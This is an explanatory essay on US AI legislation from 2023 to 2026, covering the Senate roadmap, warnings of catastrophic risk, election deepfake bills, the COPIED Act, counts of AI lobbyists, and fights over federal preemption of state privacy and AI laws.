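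Klar and Shapero also wrote that the roadmap seemed to "sidestep" calls for new laws to regulate AI. This was mostly right. The senators did not adopt the licensing system or the private right of action that Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed, and The Washington Times (2024) reported that the roadmap contained no specific legislation. But according to Mintz, they asked Congress to pass a comprehensive data privacy law and set transparency requirements for AI. They also wanted committees to consider banning some uses of AI, such as social scoring, in which a government rates its citizens on their behavior.

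Most of the reactions Miller and Hendrix collected were critical, though IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, praised the document. Frazier (2024) noted in *The Road to Regulating AI* that critics objected to the emphasis on innovation and the lack of detail. According to KUOW, a Seattle public radio station, Schumer replied that Congress "can't and won't solve every challenge AI presents today" but could lay down a base of bipartisan proposals. Klar and Shapero quoted his statement that the group had identified areas of consensus and that the committees now had to develop legislation "with urgency and humility."

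That defense is weaker because the group had already spent a year on the subject by May 2024, and Blumenthal and Hawley had shown that a Democrat and a Republican could agree on something much more specific. Still, agreement between two senators didn't mean a bill could get 60 votes. Hours after the roadmap came out, a Senate committee split along party lines over two bills on AI in elections. Mintz thought comprehensive legislation was unlikely to pass before that Congress ended, and none did.

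### Everyday risks and warnings of catastrophe

The newsletter's lead items on AI were mostly about familiar harms. Jobs came first in the report on Altman's testimony, followed by intellectual property. In July the main concerns were scams, hiring discrimination and national security, and in October they were jobs and bias. The Hill's wider coverage regularly raised concerns about false information. Privacy got little space, though Klar had written a lot about it before. The item on the roadmap did not mention the senators' call for a privacy law.

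Klar did report warnings of worse harms in March 2023. *Experts sound alarm on AI* (Klar and Kagubare, 2023) led with an open letter from Musk and others who wanted AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The article quoted the letter's claim of "profound risks to society and humanity," but its examples of what worried people about ChatGPT were false information and biased results.

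The signers' larger concern was that companies were racing to build systems that even their creators could not understand, predict or reliably control. They asked whether society should risk "loss of control of our civilization." *Musk, experts warn of ‘risks to society’*, The Hill's longer report, which has no byline, includes both passages and the signers' requests for new regulators and for liability when AI causes harm. The newsletter item quoted the letter on "the dangerous race" to build ever-larger, unpredictable models, but it left out the question about losing control and both requests.

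The newsletter's report on Altman's testimony quoted his fear that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world" but did not specify the harm, partly because the hearing was also vague about catastrophe. Altman said only that the harm could happen in many ways, and senators did not press him very hard. Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman went on to talk about jobs.

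Klar and Kagubare ended their account of the July briefing with John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, who said AI could make our lives better, "if it doesn't kill us first." They did not say whether he or anyone else had a particular danger in mind. After the first forum, Musk said AI was "potentially harmful to all humans everywhere," according to Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI* (2023). The Hill's newsletter quoted a milder remark of his about "a potential danger to the public." In October, Klar and Shapero gave one sentence to a new OpenAI team that would study catastrophic risks, including chemical and biological threats.

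The omission made the policy debate harder to follow, although a daily digest can't examine every claim it reports and senators did talk mostly about jobs and false information. Altman wanted licenses for future models that only a few companies could build. That makes little sense as a response to biased hiring software or chatbot mistakes, which were already problems in 2023, but more if the worry is that a much more powerful system could do great damage before anyone could sue.

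### Federal AI safety legislation since the roadmap

The Congress that heard Altman in 2023 ended in January 2025 without passing any of the comprehensive legislation that Schumer, Cantwell and Blumenthal had thought possible. In December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a narrower bill he had written with Blumenthal, which would have stopped AI companies from using Section 230 as a defense in lawsuits over generative AI. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it by objecting. Another bill, by Republican John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would have required transparency reports on high-impact AI systems. The Commerce Committee approved it in July 2024, but the full Senate never voted on it.

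The industry leaders' show of hands in 2023 was not binding, and Altman's position had changed by the time he returned to the Senate in May 2025. Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* that he told a largely friendly Commerce Committee that ill-considered rules must not slow the United States in its race with China. The other executives at the hearing also urged a hands-off approach, which Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called a notable shift for industry leaders such as Altman.

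In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to put them through an Energy Department testing program before releasing them. It has not become law.

A year later, a different group of senators seemed to have better prospects. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune were working on an AI safety bill in September 2026. Gold's sources considered it the only viable option before 2027. Thune's involvement matters because he is now the majority leader and largely controls floor time, and Cruz's matters because he had blocked the earlier bill. Gold also reported that a resigning Anthropic researcher had jolted some lawmakers by saying that people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end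 of the decade."

Senators were still holding private briefings on AI in 2026. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, arranged one on its dangers for September 16, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. The three speakers, a very different group from Schumer's executives, were Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI; Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk; and Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had published the 2023 pause letter.

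Without a federal safety law, much still depends on what companies have promised. In July 2023, ten days after the Senate's classified briefing, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The companies agreed to test their systems before release, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The commitments did not create a licensing agency or give anyone a new right to sue, and they set no penalty for breaking them.

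## Election deepfakes, AI lobbying and the states

State legislatures moved faster than Congress on AI in 2024, especially on deepfakes in elections. Klar's newsletters covered one of the state bills, a surge in AI lobbying and a federal privacy bill that would have overridden state laws. Congress has since had a similar argument over whether states may write their own AI rules. By the fall of 2026, it had not passed a law on election deepfakes or one that blocks state AI laws.

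### New Hampshire's disclosure bill

In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got robocalls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the state's primary. Steve Kramer, a Democratic operative, admitted he was behind the calls and said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI in politics. The attorney general's office said the calls violated the state's voter suppression law, but a jury acquitted Kramer in June 2025.

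The state House responded in March 2024 by passing, without debate, a bill on political advertising. Klar and Shapero reported in *New Hampshire moves on AI election rules* that the bill would require advertisers who used deceptive AI within 90 days of an election to disclose it. Advertisers would have to state that the material was generated or manipulated by AI and "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur" (quoted in NHPR, 2024).

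The bill exempts satire and parody, so a comedian could imitate a candidate's voice without a label. This protects a very old kind of political speech, but someone still has to decide what qualifies. A clip that was obviously a parody on the account that first posted it may look genuine when other people share it without that context.

A disclosure rule also depends on the advertiser's willingness to comply. An identifiable campaign will probably do so, but someone who wants to fool voters has no reason to label a fake. The bill, which became law on August 2, 2024, according to AGORA's *New Hampshire HB 1596 (AI Usage in Political Advertising)*, partly addresses this problem. Candidates and election officials can sue those responsible for a deepfake of them that breaks the law (Richardson, 2024, *New Hampshire law requires more transparency in AI-generated political ads*), though they first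 have to find out who made it.

Klar and Shapero described the vote as part of a national trend. They cited Voting Rights Lab, which tracks election legislation and had counted more than 100 bills on AI and election disinformation proposed in 39 state legislatures. Four months later, Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, said 18 states had passed laws on the subject. Most of those laws required disclaimers, but Minnesota and Texas had banned some deepfakes of candidates.

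### The federal bills and the free speech objection

Klobuchar and Josh Hawley's Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would go further than New Hampshire's law. It would ban distributing materially deceptive AI depictions of federal candidates to influence an election or raise money, and let the depicted candidates sue. A separate bill by Klobuchar and Lisa Murkowski, an Alaska Republican, would require disclaimers on political ads substantially created or altered by AI. Feiner reported in *Senate committee passes three bills to safeguard elections from AI* that the Senate Rules Committee approved each bill 9-2 in May 2024, on the day Schumer's roadmap came out.

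On July 31, the day after the Senate passed KOSA, Klobuchar asked for unanimous consent to pass the ban. Deb Fischer of Nebraska, the committee's senior Republican, objected. She said the bill was too broad, would cover ads made with common editing programs, and used vague terms that would "inevitably chill" protected speech, according to the Congressional Record (2024). In committee, she had also argued that the ban would restrict unpaid political speech, which federal campaign finance law had not done in 50 years, and that state legislatures were better placed to make such rules.

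Klobuchar replied that the bill exempted parody, satire and news reporting, and that lawyers from both parties had drafted it narrowly so it would survive in court. She added that a conservative like Hawley would not have sponsored a radical bill. She also said the country could not rely on a patchwork of laws covering perhaps half the states when the elections at stake were federal.

Fischer overstated how much the bill would ban, since an advertisement with an AI-generated background would not be a deceptive depiction of a candidate. Her point about unpaid speech is harder to answer, because the exemptions depend on the kind of clip, not on whether anyone paid to run it. An ordinary person who posted a clip might have to persuade a court that it was satire.

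On the Senate floor, Klobuchar discussed one such case, a video Elon Musk had just shared that imitated Vice President Kamala Harris's voice to say things she had never said. Klobuchar accepted that it was a parody and that the ban would not apply, but she thought it should carry a disclaimer, which her bill with Murkowski would require. Under New Hampshire's exemption, the video would not have needed one. In October 2024, after the video's creator sued, a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes because it probably violated the First Amendment. California's law differed from the Senate bills, but the ruling suggests that Fischer's concern was more than a pretext.

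Klobuchar and Hawley reintroduced the ban in March 2025. It was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1213*. Congress has passed a law against intimate deepfakes, the Take It Down Act of May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Klar and Shapero had noted growing support for action on such images in their 2024 newsletters. Few politicians want to defend these images, whereas a ban on fake political speech has to avoid restricting real political speech.

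### The COPIED Act

In July 2024, Klar reported on a Senate bill on deepfakes and the material companies use to train AI. Maria Cantwell, Marsha Blackburn and Martin Heinrich called it the COPIED Act, short for Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media. Klar's report opened with the control the bill would give journalists and artists over AI training.

People would exercise this control by labeling their work with provenance information, which records where a piece of content came from. Companies that develop or share AI systems would have to allow this labeling within two years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop the standards, and nobody would be allowed to remove or tamper with the label. Using labeled work to train a model without permission would be illegal, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Blackburn,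 Heinrich Introduce Legislation to Increase Transparency, Combat AI Deepfakes*. A newspaper could therefore refuse permission or set a price. If a developer ignored its terms, the newspaper, the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general could sue.

This is less control than Klar's first sentence suggests. The training ban, as the sponsors described it, protects only work with a label, so a songwriter who had never attached one would gain little. The ban also could not remove a song from a model already trained on it.

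Publishers, broadcasters, record companies and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the bill. Writing for the digital rights group Public Knowledge, Macpherson (2024) objected in *The COPIED Act Is an End Run around Copyright Law* that the bill would restrict how everyone can build on copyrighted work, not just large AI developers. Copyright law allows some uses without the owner's permission, such as for criticism or parody. If a label on a work could forbid those uses, owners would gain a new and stronger right that Congress had not debated as a change to copyright.

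The Senate Commerce Committee later announced that the same three senators had reintroduced the bill. Courts are now considering whether developers need permission to train on published work. In September 2026 the Justice Department sided with OpenAI in the company's copyright dispute with The New York Times (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### Counting AI lobbyists

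As more AI bills appeared, more companies hired lobbyists to influence them. Klar and Shapero reported in *AI lobbying surged in 2023* that the number of lobbyists engaging the White House on AI rose from 322 in the first quarter of 2023 to 931 in the fourth. The figures came from a May 2024 study by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group.

For *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC*, Cheng and Tanglis (2024) searched the issues listed in five years of lobbying disclosures from the House database for "artificial intelligence," "(AI)," "autonomous" and "facial recognition." After removing false matches, they counted each pairing of a client and a lobbyist once, so a lobbyist hired by both Apple and Oracle would count twice. They found 3,410 pairings in 2023, more than double the 2022 figure, involving only 2,136 different people.

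The newsletter item did not explain this, and it got a few numbers wrong. It reported 322 lobbyists in the first quarter, when the study's figure was 323, and gave the annual total as 3,140. It also said the number of clients rose 120 percent, but the increase from 272 to 566 was 108 percent. These errors don't change the trend, which is too large to be a product of the counting method.

The trend is weak evidence of influence, however. A disclosure lists the issues and the agencies a lobbyist contacted, but not how long they talked or whether anyone changed their mind. A lobbyist who spent the year on AI counts the same as one who raised it once. Intuit, which makes tax software, had 64 lobbyists on the list and Microsoft had 60, so the count may partly reflect the size of a company's whole lobbying team. Spending on AI lobbying is also hard to isolate. Cheng and Tanglis cited an estimate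 by OpenSecrets, which tracks political spending, that organizations lobbying on AI spent $957 million in 2023, but that figure covers all their lobbying.

Lobbying of the White House rose sharply around President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which gave many agencies new work. Companies may have shaped the order, or they may have hired lobbyists because it was coming and would affect them. Both explanations are plausible, and neither the timing nor the number of lobbyists is enough to tell them apart.

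Cheng and Tanglis concluded that corporate interests were probably having a disproportionate influence on AI law. They found that corporations and their trade groups hired 85 percent of the lobbyists, which shows a disproportionate presence. To show influence, they would have needed to compare what the lobbyists asked for with what officials then did. The newsletter quoted only Mike Tanglis, who said it was generally bad for the public when the leading voices on an issue "stand to make billions of dollars." His concern is reasonable, but Public Citizen lobbies too, and a second view would have helped readers judge the numbers.

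An account of a particular meeting can be better evidence because it can connect a request to a result. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* described a televised White House meeting in December 2025 where industry insiders, including the lobbyist Bruce Mehlman, successfully pressed for measures such as more exports of AI chips. However, the administration may have wanted those measures anyway.

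More than 3,500 lobbyists, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported lobbying on AI in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. The better 2023 comparison is the 2,136 individuals rather than the 3,410 pairings, because a share of all federal lobbyists only makes sense as a count of people. The group used its findings to urge Congress to reject blanket preemption of state AI laws.

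### What the privacy bills showed about preemption

Congress had already argued about preemption, the overriding of state law, when it considered two data privacy bills. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have set national rules for how companies collect and use personal data. A House committee approved it 53-2 in July 2022. California Democrats Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán voted against it because it would have overridden parts of their state's privacy law, which was the strongest in the country.

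Eshoo proposed an amendment to let states set stricter rules than the federal standard. Without it, the bill would prevent them from doing so in the areas it covered. The committee rejected the amendment. Its chair, Frank Pallone, said the amendment would undo the compromises that had won Republican support and leave no "true federal standard," according to The Hill's *House panel advances landmark federal data privacy bill*.

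Republicans argued that a national rule would spare companies, especially small ones, the cost of following a different law in every state, and would protect people in the many states that had no privacy law. Eshoo conceded the second point, saying the bill would be an improvement for much of the country, though not for Californians.

In a statement quoted by JD Supra, a legal news site, Eshoo said that Congress had usually dealt with the patchwork of state laws by letting states pass stronger protections where these were compatible with federal law. She added that states needed flexibility to respond to changes in technology. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, another Californian, took the same side. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation* blamed the state's lobbying for obstructing a strong bill. The bill also faced an obstacle in the Senate because Cantwell,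 who chaired the Commerce Committee, did not support it.

Cantwell wrote the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024 with Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who by then chaired the House committee. Under the bill, users could opt out of targeted advertising and of transfers of their data, according to Klar and Shapero in *Senate panel to discuss AI, privacy concerns*. As a compromise between the parties, it included preemption for Republicans and a private right of action for Democrats.

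The compromise failed, and the committee canceled the June 2024 markup that was also to cover KOSA. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise cited the right to sue as one of the problems, according to The Hill's *Data privacy bill markup canceled after House leadership opposition*. Some of the bill's likely supporters had also turned against it because a revised draft cut civil rights protections, CyberScoop reported. Different groups rejected compromises on preemption in 2022 and 2024.

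Whether preemption is a good trade depends on how strong the federal law is and how often Congress will update it. Congress has a poor record on updates. It passed the children's privacy law in 1998 and has still not extended it to teenagers. A national privacy standard might have clearly benefited most Americans in its first year but served them less well by its tenth, with states still unable to improve on it.

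### State AI laws and the attempts to block them

At the start of hearings on AI bills in April 2024, California state senator Tom Umberg said the state was not waiting for Congress to settle the question and that whatever it passed would have effects far beyond its borders, according to The Hill and Pluribus News' *California opens AI debate* (2024). Supporters of a national rule could use those wider effects as an argument against him, since voters elsewhere have no say in California's laws.

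In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. The privacy bills would have replaced the state laws they overrode with a federal one, but the moratorium included no federal replacement. It might have stopped New Hampshire from enforcing its rules on deepfakes. The Senate voted 99-1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

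Republicans were trying again by November to stop states from enforcing their AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order meant to thwart state regulation of AI, partly by telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. An executive order does not repeal a state law, so the department would still have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. EPIC, a privacy group that has contested each federal move toward preemption since then, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

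The most detailed proposal in Congress came in June 2026 from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. For three years, their draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would override a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

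Unlike the moratorium, the draft includes federal rules. Developers of the most advanced models would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office said these standards would "federalize" the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could enforce them.

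Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Eshoo had made the same complaint about the privacy bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts."

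The line between development and use is sensible in principle. A company usually trains one model for the whole country, so a state's rule on training affects everyone, while a state can regulate a local employer or a political advertisement without affecting the rest of the country. New Hampshire's deepfake law would probably survive the draft, and so would the law California passed in September 2026 to stop employers from leaving firing decisions to AI alone. Other laws are harder to classify in practice. California also set up systems that month for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors, and a court might see those as rules on development.

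In July, House members introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and transparency reports from developers of the most advanced systems (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and the White House signed a voluntary safety accord with the leading companies. California's governor signed another 13 AI bills the day after the accord.
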